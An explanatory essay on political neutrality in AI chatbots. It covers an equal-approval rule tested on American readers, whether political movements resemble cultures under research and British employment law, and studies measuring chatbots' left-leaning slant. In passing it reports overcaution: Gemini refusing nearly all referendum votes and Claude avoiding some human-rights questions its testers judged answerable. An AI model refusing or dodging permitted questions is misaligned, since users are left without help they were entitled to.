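Suppose a user asks whether the country should tax carbon, and a developer tests four answers on supporters and opponents of the tax. The case for the tax scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.40 with opponents, and the case against scores 0.45 and 0.78. An answer that sets out both cases scores 0.66 and 0.64, and a bland remark that the issue is complicated scores 0.50 with each side. Both sides prefer the answer with both cases to the bland remark, so the remark is not on the frontier and the developer drops it, even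 though its scores are equal. The gap between the two sides is 0.40 for the case in favour, 0.33 for the case against and 0.02 for the answer with both cases, so the developer chooses the answer with both cases.

Without the frontier, a developer could satisfy the rule with answers that everyone disliked equally. Even with it, equality can lower one side's score by much more than it raises the other's. The rule favors an answer that scores 0.71 with both sides over one that scores 0.80 with one side and 0.70 with the other, although the first side loses 0.09 and the second gains only 0.01. Stray and colleagues accept that some situations may call for a different balance, and their formula allows for one.

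They justify equal approval partly by Rawls's veil of ignorance and partly by the purpose of neutrality, which in their view is to keep the trust of people who disagree, as a mediator must. To the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves existing inequality, they reply that equal approval gives a small minority's opinion of an answer as much weight as a large majority's, and that the sides often disagree about which of them is more powerful.

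### What American readers approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they chose one survey question that divided people into two sides and adapted ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heated, as prompts. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers.

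In the study, 7,434 people in the United States each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated every answer they read on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The resulting dataset, called PARETO, has 208,152 ratings. The table shows each kind of answer's average approval across the 20 issues and the number of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

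| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

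The default answers of four of the five models pleased the liberal side more, and GPT's had the widest gap. But on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the defaults pleased the conservative side more. Grok was almost even overall, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Its default answers reached the frontier on just one issue. Like the bland remark about the carbon tax, they were about equally popular with both sides but less popular than they could have been.

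Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only six points, or about 8 per cent, lower than its approval of answers that argued its own side. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This suggests that most people do not need a chatbot to agree with them in order to approve of it.

Balanced answers were much less welcome on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Someone with that view would see a rule that gives both sides a hearing as favouring the wrong side, much as Fisher and colleagues would predict.

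The choice of statement also matters. Agreement that an answer was fair fell by no more than 2 per cent on average when the answer went from one-sided to balanced. People can evidently recognise an answer as fair and still like it a little less. An earlier account of the idea, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a survey asking whether an answer fairly represented the reader's view. That question is closer to what a movement can reasonably demand.

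Results might differ somewhat in a real product. Participants judged a reply to a stranger's question, and only once. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might grow tired of hearing the other side, or might come to trust it more. Participants also had nothing to gain by being harsh. If OpenAI trained its models to equalise approval, a movement could shift the answers in its favour by telling its members to disapprove of everything, since training would then aim to raise their scores to match the other side's. A company could limit this by surveying random samples instead of counting complaints, but organised groups would still have a reason to understate their approval.

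Stray and colleagues also divide people by issue rather than by movement. Participants' opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative, and many held a mixture of positions. Under their rule, a conservative who supports unions counts as a union supporter. The conservative movement as such has no say, and neither do its leaders, so the rule avoids ranking movements.

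### A separate model for each community

A developer could also leave neutrality to the market. If conservatives, socialists and Catholics each have a chatbot, no single chatbot has to please everyone. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity, and compare it to a press in which biased newspapers balance one another. Under their definition, the variance between different models' answers to a question must exceed some threshold.

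Gab's Arya is an existing example. Its conservative users get a congenial model without asking ChatGPT's users to accept the same, and Gab need not show that conservatism deserves special respect. Offering such a model is much easier to defend than demanding that a general-purpose chatbot adopt the movement's views. But Arya was unreliable when Brookings tested it, and Fisher and colleagues noted that most models still leaned liberal, so the market did not yet offer the variety that this kind of neutrality requires. Users would also have to know each model's leanings, perhaps from a "political nutrition label".

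The main objection is that separate chatbots would split the public between different sources of information. If supporters and opponents of closing a town's school each ask their own side's chatbot to explain the budget, they may arrive at the meeting with different figures as well as different priorities. Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that hostile groups trust separately. Their study did not test whether separate models would make people more divided, so they base this preference on other research and judgement.

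Supporters of a single rule would still allow partisan models that campaign, as long as there are also a number of widely used models that people on all sides trust. A socialist could then use a socialist chatbot to prepare a speech and a shared one to check a school's budget. This arrangement makes the behavior of the shared models more important, since political opponents would all rely on them.

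### Deciding what is contested and who counts as a side

A rule about contested questions cannot determine which questions are contested. Fisher and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly, without balancing one side against another. GPT-4o did so 65 per cent of the time. Claude gave several viewpoints in 69 per cent of its answers and avoided the question in another 17 per cent. Fisher and colleagues considered Claude's answers too cautious, but the activist who objected in City Journal to Anthropic's use of the same Declaration might have thought them appropriate.

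Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but expect their rule to favour accuracy because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which they leave for later research to test. On climate change the rule could easily fail, since people who reject the science may prefer a vaguer answer to an accurate one. Someone would have to exempt the question from the rule beforehand, as Anthropic does when it tells Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

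Choosing the sides is just as difficult. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that starts with a survey of n people and a chosen number of sides, k. It guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. With 1,000 people and four sides, the threshold is 250. A group of 120 libertarians would have no guarantee, but would gain one if the developer allowed ten sides, which lowers the threshold to 100. The method counts people instead of judging ideas, so the developer does not have to decide whether libertarianism is reasonable. But the developer still has to choose k, how similar two people's views must be, and whom to survey. A position on gun ownership that is common in Texas might miss the threshold in a worldwide sample.

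The number of people who hold a view cannot be the only test either. Stray and colleagues would exclude some positions, such as imminent incitement to violence, however many people held them. OpenAI's 2025 Spec also forbade models to praise or help extremist agendas that promote violence. Most people would support both exclusions, but both depend on a judgement about what a view permits, which a survey cannot provide.

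Developers currently make these judgements. Lawfare notes that lab employees write most of the text of documents such as the Spec and Claude's constitution, with some outside consultation. Under a single rule, a company would therefore still have to rank some claims, but it would replace a long series of decisions about particular complainants with a few general ones, which it could publish and others could dispute. A libertarian who thought a threshold of 250 was too high could argue for 100, but would have to accept that socialists, and any other group of 100, would then qualify too.

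## Whether political movements resemble cultures

With a single rule, developers would not have to decide whether conservatism resembles a culture, but anyone who asks for deference to a movement has to show that the movement does. The arguments for deference depend on four features of cultures: people seldom choose their culture, parents pass it on to their children, it shapes life well beyond politics, and a majority with different customs can easily override it.

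Cultures have these features to different degrees. Some people convert to Judaism, and some Amish teenagers leave the community for good, so a movement could fall short on one feature and still arguably resemble a culture. Political scientists have measured several of the features, but mostly among supporters of political parties, who are easier to count than environmentalists or libertarians. Their findings are less informative about movements that cut across parties or have no party of their own.

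### Party loyalty as an identity

Political scientists disagree about why people stay loyal to a party. On the instrumental account, a voter backs the Democrats for their policies and would leave if those policies changed. On the expressive account, being a Democrat is part of who the voter is, much like supporting a football club, and the loyalty can survive many policy changes.

*Expressive Partisanship* (Huddy, Mason and Aarøe, 2015) compared the two accounts in four studies. Identity was measured with several questions, such as how often a person says "we" when talking about the party. This scale explained campaign participation better than the strength of people's stances on the issues they cared about. In experiments, strong identifiers became angrier than weak ones when they read that their party might lose an election, and were more pleased when they read that it would win. People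 with firm, consistent positions on issues reacted no more strongly than anyone else. *Expressive versus instrumental partisanship in multiparty European systems* (Huddy, Bankert and Davies, 2018) found that partisans in four European democracies behaved similarly, although the strength of party identification varied between countries.

Disagreement about ideas seems to matter as well as identity. In experiments summarised by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Emily West reminded people of their party identity. Republicans then expressed more racial resentment, in line with their party's norm, but the reminder did not account for the hostility between the parties.

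These studies support Uwe Peters's view that politics is part of many people's identity. They offer less support for making a chatbot follow a movement's norms. If Republicans are attached mainly to their party and its victories, they may stay loyal when the party reverses its position on trade. A chatbot that deferred to them would then have to reverse its position too, following the party's leaders more than any settled custom.

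### How many voters hold an ideology

The American political scientist Philip Converse raised a more basic difficulty in his 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". A movement's programme links many positions, so a conservative who wants lower taxes is also expected to want fewer regulations. Converse doubted that most voters made such links. In a 1956 national survey he used, Americans explained what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Only 2.5 per cent relied on an ideology in their answers, and another 9 per cent used ideological terms but did not seem to depend on them or fully understand them. The largest group, 42 per cent, talked about how parties helped or hurt groups such as farmers or workers. The rest credited or blamed parties for good and bad times, or mentioned no issue at all.

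Interviewers questioned many of the same people again in 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, so many people switched sides that Converse concluded most had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Their party loyalties changed much less.

Later researchers challenged this conclusion. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions, more than a lack of real opinions, had made the answers unstable. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject, which cancels out much of the error in any single question. Measured this way, opinions could be nearly as stable as party loyalty. But people can hold stable opinions on separate subjects without having an ideology. Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe reviewed decades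 of surveys in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017) and largely agreed with Converse.

Defenders of deference can answer that many Catholics could not explain the Trinity either, and nobody concludes that Catholicism is not a culture. But those Catholics may still share practices, such as fasting in Lent and burying their dead with a Mass, and a chatbot could respect these. A movement's programme, by contrast, consists mostly of doctrine. If only its activists hold the whole programme, a chatbot that adopted it for every conservative user would impose the activists' views on many people who had never accepted them.

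### What parents pass on

Children often inherit their parents' politics, though less reliably than their religion. In 1965 researchers interviewed a national sample of American high-school seniors and their parents. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi reported in 1968 that 59 per cent of the students shared their parent's broad allegiance, whether Democratic, Republican or independent, while 7 per cent identified with the opposite party. In 74 per cent of the pairs, student and parent named the same religious denomination.

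Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2001), in *Politics Across Generations*, followed up with the same families. The seniors of 1965 had children of their own by the 1990s, so the researchers could compare two generations of parents and children. They found that the newer parents passed on their politics in much the same way as the older ones. Parents were most successful at this when the family often talked about politics and the parents gave consistent signals. People who had picked up their parents' politics early also changed less as adults.

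Looking back on the early research, Jennings and colleagues note that parents were best at passing on attitudes toward concrete, central objects that people had strong feelings about, and much less successful with abstract ones. A child can learn at the dinner table that the family votes Democratic, but is less likely to learn a theory of the proper limits of government.

Inheritance is also far from complete. Cox (2024), in *Why Republican Parents Raise Democratic Daughters*, notes that parents are not the only influence on a child's politics. Even in 1965, when the students still lived at home, in about a third of the student-parent pairs one was an independent and the other was not.

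### A way of life beyond politics

Bertrand and Kamenica (2023), in *Coming Apart?*, measured the cultural distance between several pairs of American groups, including rich and poor, men and women, and liberals and conservatives. They did this by testing how accurately one could guess a person's group from other facts, such as what the person watched or bought, or what they named a baby. More accurate guesses meant a greater distance, and guesses no better than a coin toss meant no measurable distance.

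Liberals and conservatives have grown further apart in social attitudes over the past four decades. Most of the other gaps that Bertrand and Kamenica measured showed no such growth, and the American Economic Association, which published the study, described the distance between many groups as roughly constant since the 1960s. Some political differences extend to private life. Chicago Booth Review's *No, America Is Not More Divided Than Ever Before* mentions that conservatives prefer more masculine names for boys than liberals do.

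This is fairly weak evidence for treating the two sides as cultures. Social attitudes come close to defining who is a liberal or a conservative, so a growing gap there shows that the two sides disagree more, but it is little evidence that they eat, work or spend their evenings differently. A computer can also guess which side someone is on by combining many small tendencies, none of which amounts to a custom of the kind that visibly sets an Amish family apart from its neighbours.

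The averages could hide small communities in which politics does organise daily life, such as a town built around one union. But a national movement could not use those communities' claim to deference on behalf of its other supporters.

### A minority that can win the next election

Political movements differ from cultural minorities mainly in that they can, and intend to, become the majority by persuading others, which French speakers in Canada cannot do. British campaigners for leaving the European Union spent years on the fringe before winning the 2016 referendum, and in the United States a conservative is already president.

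But a movement's members can be exposed to mistreatment even where its ideas are legal and it contests elections. Redfearn, a British bus driver in Bradford, carried mostly vulnerable passengers of Asian origin. In 2004 he won a council seat for the British National Party, which was hostile to racial minorities. His employer dismissed him, although it had considered him a "first-class employee" and nobody had complained about how he treated passengers. He had not worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated his freedom of association by giving him no way to challenge the dismissal. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust*, a later case about another nationalist, quotes the court's warning that a law allowing dismissal solely for party membership "carries with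 it the potential for abuse".

The court said it was not there to judge the party's ideas. Redfearn needed protection because his employer could take away his living. Members of a political movement of any size can be vulnerable in this way, even if the movement is nothing like a culture.

### How British law sorts political beliefs

British judges have spent years deciding which political beliefs deserve the same protection as a religion. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people for their religion or "philosophical belief", but does not define that term. The leading case, brought under earlier regulations, began when Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, alleged that it had dismissed him because he believed in man-made climate change and the moral duties that followed from it. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that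 such a belief could qualify. Brightmine's *Spiritual guidance on religion and belief* reports that the judges thought the belief was probably political, but held that a political belief could also be philosophical.

The judgment in *Grainger v Nicholson* set five conditions, which an official code of practice now repeats. The belief must:

- be genuinely held;
- be a belief, as opposed to an opinion or viewpoint based on the information available at present;
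- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and free of conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

The belief must also have a status or cogency similar to that of a religious belief, though it need not be a complete system of thought. Meeting these conditions is not enough to win the case. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) explains that Nicholson still had to be cross-examined on whether he was sincere, and to show that he had lost his job because of the belief.

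None of the conditions concerns ancestry, upbringing or membership of a community. Under the code, a belief must affect how a person lives or sees the world, but someone who became a socialist last year could meet that condition just as well as someone from three generations of socialists. British law therefore gives some political beliefs the same protection as religion, whether or not the believers resemble a culture.

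Keith Henderson, an organiser for the GMB trade union, was a "left-wing democratic socialist". Law & Religion UK's *Is socialism a "protected belief"?* (2015) describes his beliefs, which included giving workers a share in managing the companies that employ them. A tribunal found that the GMB had dismissed him fairly for gross misconduct but had also discriminated against him for his socialism. The appeal judge overturned the finding of discrimination in 2015, calling the link between Henderson's beliefs and his treatment "unsupported speculation", according to Personnel Today. Nobody had challenged the ruling that his socialism qualified for protection. The judge also rejected the union's suggestion that a philosophical belief deserves less protection than a religious one, since it may be just as fundamental to a person's character. People who think political communities should have the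 same standing as religious ones can cite this reasoning.

Maya Forstater, a researcher at a think tank, believes that sex cannot change and that people should not confuse it with gender identity. The think tank did not renew her fellowship after colleagues complained about her posts. A tribunal first ruled that her belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that ruling in *Maya Forstater v CGD Europe and Others* (2021), holding that a belief fails this condition only if expressing it would be akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. Forstater's belief was widely shared and did not seek to destroy the rights of trans people, so it easily met the condition. A new Employment Tribunal (2022) later upheld some of her discrimination complaints.

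Sean Corby worked for Acas, a public body that settles workplace disputes. He opposed critical race theory, which treats racism as built into laws and institutions, because he thought it divided people. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that his beliefs about race qualified for legal protection. Personnel Today quotes the tribunal as saying that they concerned "the best way of eliminating racism in society". According to DAC Beachcroft's *Religion and belief discrimination*, his views on feminism did not qualify because the tribunal did not think that feminists in general held the views he was attacking. Corby's case matters for the argument about chatbots because critical race theory is also on President Trump's list of suspect ideas. British law protects a person who rejects the theory, and someone who accepts it could presumably qualify too.

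Steven Thomas, a temporary manager in the National Health Service, had stood for election for the English Democrats. He said the trust ended his contract because of his English nationalism, while the trust said he had given misleading information when he applied. The tribunal accepted that his nationalism was sincere, weighty and coherent, and that English nationalism could in principle qualify as a protected belief. But his version included the view that England should ban Islam unless Muslims "Anglicised" it, and he had once posted the hashtag "RemoveAllMuslims". The judge concluded that a belief expressed with such prejudice was not worthy of respect.

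By the time of Thomas's appeal, the Forstater ruling had made the test easier to meet, but he still lost. According to Law & Religion UK's *“English Nationalism”, anti-Islamic views and the limits on philosophical belief* (2024), the appeal judge found that his nationalism left no place in British society for Muslims, and so shared features with Nazism. Another employment tribunal had rejected a similar claim the year before in *Mr A Cave v The Open University*. The condition has also excluded people on the left. The tribunal in Thomas's case cited an earlier decision against socialists who wanted to overthrow the state by revolution.

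British law thus protects several directly opposed beliefs and excludes very few because of their content, so it would be hard to accuse it of favouring one movement. Decisions of the lowest tribunals, including both of Corby's, do not bind later panels, which could decide differently on some of these beliefs.

### Belief in a philosophy and support for a party

Mrs Fairbanks, who worked for a drug and alcohol charity in Lancashire, had been a councillor for the UK Independence Party (UKIP). She said that the charity had mistreated her because of her politics. Her claim in *Mrs C Fairbanks v Change Grow Live*, which the Employment Tribunal heard in September 2024, depended on whether she had a philosophical belief at all. Asked to name the belief, she said that Britain should be outside the European Union, that she opposed illegal migration and halal slaughter, and that she would be happy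 to leave the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judge accepted that Fairbanks sincerely held all four views and that they were worthy of respect, but ruled that they were opinions rather than philosophical beliefs. A belief in national sovereignty might have linked some of them and might have qualified, but Fairbanks had not mentioned one, and the judge declined to infer it. Her employer's lawyer pointed out that if wanting to leave the European Union were a philosophical belief, more than half the electorate would hold one.

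The Law Society of Scotland's *Belief in the system* describes a case in which a tribunal thought that strongly identifying with a party and actively working for it could amount to a philosophical belief, but that merely joining or supporting one would not.

This distinction runs almost opposite to the evidence about what parents pass on to their children. They pass on party loyalty better than abstract ideas, and that loyalty is what most resembles belonging to a people or a faith. British law gives stronger protection to someone who can state a coherent philosophy, which Converse's findings suggest most voters would struggle to do, as Fairbanks did. A movement cannot easily cite inherited loyalty to show that it is a culture and then cite Henderson's case to show that the law treats it like one, because the two arguments describe different people, though the miner's granddaughter might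 fit both.

Party supporters have some separate protection. After Redfearn's victory, Parliament changed the law in 2013 so that people dismissed for their political opinions or affiliation could claim unfair dismissal without first working for the usual two years. They still have to persuade a tribunal that the dismissal was unfair. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Scottish Federation of Housing Associations v Polly* (2022) shows how narrow this exception is. Polly Jones lost her job soon after asking permission to stand for Parliament for Labour. She accepted that her employer did not object to Labour in particular, and her contract required her to stay politically neutral, so the judge held that the exception did not cover her. But he agreed that her belief in taking part in democracy was a philosophical belief, so she could still pursue a discrimination claim.

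### Political affiliation in American law

American law protects political affiliation less evenly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not politics. The federal agency that enforces it says political philosophies do not count as religious beliefs. In many states, a private company can therefore dismiss someone for being a Republican. An American in Forstater's position would usually need to show that the belief was religious, or find a local law that covered it.

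Some local laws in the United States protect employees' political affiliation or activity. The District of Columbia forbids employers to discriminate over party affiliation, and California forbids them to control their employees' political activities. In 1976 and 1980, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally bars public officials from dismissing staff for supporting the wrong party, except in jobs that genuinely require party loyalty.

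A conservative who wants American AI companies to treat the movement like a religion therefore cannot say that federal law already does. The British cases support that argument better, but they also show its limits.

### Protection for believers

When Forstater won her appeal, the judges took no side in the argument over sex and gender. Croner, a firm that advises employers, stressed that the ruling did not give people with her beliefs permission to misgender trans colleagues. Lewis Silkin's *‘Gender critical’ beliefs are protected philosophical beliefs* (2021) adds that belief in gender identity is also protected, as are people who lack either belief. An employer could not affirm both beliefs, and can comply only because the law instead requires it not to punish people for which side they are on.

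Even people whose beliefs qualify for legal protection must accept limits on how they express them. In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a Christian whose school had dismissed her for Facebook posts against teaching children about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. According to DLA Piper's *Higgs v Farmor's School (2025)*, the case established that an employer may not dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief that others dislike, but may respond proportionately if the manner of expression was objectionable.

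Corby lost his main claim for a related reason. He had put eight posts about race on Acas's internal network, and four colleagues complained that they were racist. Acas rejected the complaint but told him to remove the posts and not repost them. In *Mr S Corby v Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service*, the Employment Tribunal found that Acas would have done the same to anyone whose posts had upset colleagues so much, whatever the belief behind them. It also found that Corby had brought his claims too late. He later alleged that one panel member had a conflict of interest, as AOL's *Employment tribunal accused of conflict of interest in racism row* reported. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied similar reasoning in *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Mr Ricky Garrett* and overturned findings of discrimination because the conduct that had prompted the treatment did not express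 the protected belief.

A dispute over a cake is a closer parallel to what a chatbot does. Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, expressly forbids businesses to discriminate against customers over political opinion. In 2014 a bakery there refused to make a cake bearing the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court ruled in the bakery's favour in 2018. The owners would have refused to make that cake for any customer, and the court held that the law could not make them express a political opinion they rejected.

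An AI company that closed the accounts of people who shared Forstater's beliefs would be acting much like an employer who dismissed them. But if its chatbot merely answered a question about sex and gender in terms that Forstater rejects, the company would be more like a colleague who disagrees with her, and the British cases give her no right to a colleague's agreement. The bakery case offers even less support to Erica Knight, the publicist who could not get ChatGPT to strengthen her post about Vance. Under its reasoning, a company might be free to refuse that message while helping with the one for Newsom, as long as it refused everyone who asked. Knight has a good complaint about unequal treatment, but resolving it would require more of the company than the law on protected beliefs probably does.

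## Whether chatbots put conservatives at a disadvantage

Knight can ask for redress only if the chatbot wronged someone, and one refused post is weak evidence that it did. Researchers have therefore tried to measure slant, a model's tendency to favour one political side, across many questions and models.

A slanted chatbot could harm conservatives in two ways. It could serve conservative users worse, for instance by refusing them help that it gives to liberals. Or it could give everyone the same answers but make conservative positions look weaker than they are, so that the movement loses support. A University of Washington experiment suggests that slanted answers can influence people. Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from an ordinary, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its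 side than those who used the ordinary one. The researchers had biased those versions on purpose, so an accidental lean in a commercial product might influence people less.

There are four common ways to measure slant. Questionnaires show which positions a model picks when it has to choose. Counting one-sided answers shows whether it mentions the other side's arguments. Paired requests, like Knight's two posts, show whether it helps both sides equally well. User ratings show whether people notice a slant. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

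### Questionnaires and real votes

Questionnaires like the ones Rozado gave ChatGPT in 2023 still produce similar results. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several popular models a test candidates had taken before Denmark's 2022 election. All the models scored at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

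These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree". The midpoint of an online quiz may also be far from the middle of any real electorate. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) addressed the second problem by giving 66 models a questionnaire that candidates for the Swiss parliament answer, and comparing the results with the answers of 184 elected members. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

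Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused nearly every time. Most of the other eight agreed most often with parties of the centre and centre-right. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would take in the referendums.

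One possible explanation is that some models are biased against change. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that tends to vote no will look less left-wing, whatever the proposals are about. Grok voted yes only three times out of 48, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate.

The models may also have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 questions. Barmettler argues that memory cannot explain the shift towards the centre, but a model that remembered the results would look centrist because Swiss centre parties are often on the winning side. Models did about as well on the few referendums held after their release, which is some evidence against memory. The study gives good reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a prediction of how a model would decide a concrete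 case. It is weaker evidence about the explanations that chatbots write for users, because the models could answer only yes or no.

### The Washington Post's test

In June, the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), an investigation in which it put 30 political questions to six models. A reporter marked whether each written answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Among other left-leaning positions, it favoured abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy.

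The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that, among the other models, the one from China's DeepSeek gave left-only answers 70 per cent of the time, Gab's Arya 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 43 per cent and Grok 40 per cent. Gemini gave them only 7 per cent of the time and presented both sides in all its other answers.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. The Post's system prompt had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Thirty words are barely enough for one argument and a reply to it, but Gemini presented both sides within the same limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation.

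A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the constraints in stages. The table shows the percentage of answers at each stage that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Repeat with the Post's system prompt | about 80 | 38.0 |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
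| Without any system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Without "fringe" questions as well | 15.8 | 0 |

For GPT-5.5, removing the rest of the system prompt had a larger effect than removing the word limit. The critic suspected that the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" was responsible, because it implies that the model is writing an essay, and essays often argue for one side. Further tests were consistent with this guess, but the differences were within the margin of error.

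The Post's 80 per cent figure therefore describes GPT-5.5 under unusual instructions. Someone who types a question about the death penalty into ChatGPT usually gets several paragraphs, which leave more room for both sides. The figure could still be relevant to products that need very short answers, such as voice assistants.

Mentioning both sides is also a low standard. A commenter on the critic's article pointed out that a model could always give both sides' arguments and still choose the left-wing policy whenever a user asked it to choose. The critic had partly anticipated this by having two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the overall leaning of each answer that remained after the last cut, based on its evidence, framing, hedges and conclusions. By this stricter standard, 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5 per cent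 were solidly left. For Claude the figures were 15.8 per cent and zero.

The judges may have exaggerated the lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning. The critic's judges agreed with each other on most answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those labels only record which arguments appear in an answer, which is much easier to judge than the answer's overall leaning.

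Another commenter thought that tests of this kind look for bias in the wrong place. In that commenter's experience, models have trouble following evidence and reasoning that lead away from standard feminist positions. A better test would check whether a model follows an argument equally far in either direction, since a failure there would affect users more often and be harder to notice. A third commenter asked whether a score exactly in the middle would count as neutral. The critic replied that it would depend on whether the model got that score by drawing on many perspectives or by always taking the midpoint between two sides.

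### Deciding which questions are "fringe"

In the last stage of the repeat, the critic kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One question that failed was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post had treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would say no, so a model that argues only against conquest is hardly treating them unfairly.

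The cut had a large effect. The critic's percentages fit 150 answers per model before the cut and 95 after it, which suggests that the critic dropped 11 of the 30 questions. By the same arithmetic, about 65 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the dropped questions were left-only, compared with 16 per cent of its answers to the rest. All of Claude's remaining left-only answers were to the dropped questions.

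The rule is reasonable, but it also involves a political judgment. The 30 per cent threshold is arbitrary. Lowering it to 15 per cent might bring some questions back, and raising it to 45 per cent might remove others. Opinion also changes, as with the critic's example of annexing Greenland, which was far outside the mainstream until Trump's movement took it up. If a president persuades enough of his party, a fringe question becomes mainstream, and a model that gives the same answer as before starts to look biased. The rule also counts only Democrats and Republicans. A libertarian policy that appeals to 20 per cent of each party would drop out of the test, so the test could not show whether a chatbot had treated libertarians unfairly.

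Keeping every question would be no more neutral, because it would attribute to conservatives views that most of them reject. Other questions in the Post's set asked whether to ban labour unions and whether America needs authoritarianism. A fairer test would balance these with extreme proposals from the left, such as abolishing private property, and check that a model rejected both kinds equally readily. The wording matters too. One question was "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?", and few conservatives would describe the choice that way. Testers have to decide which questions to include and how to word them, but they can publish those decisions and report how the results change under a different rule.

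### What readers notice

The Post took its questions from a study by three political scientists, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how they put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers' slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Democrats saw one too, although they had no partisan reason to complain. People rated OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, which they rated the least slanted. They rated the left-leaning slant of models from Musk's xAI as the second strongest.

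The researchers later repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models and that only Gemini had no noticeable lean.

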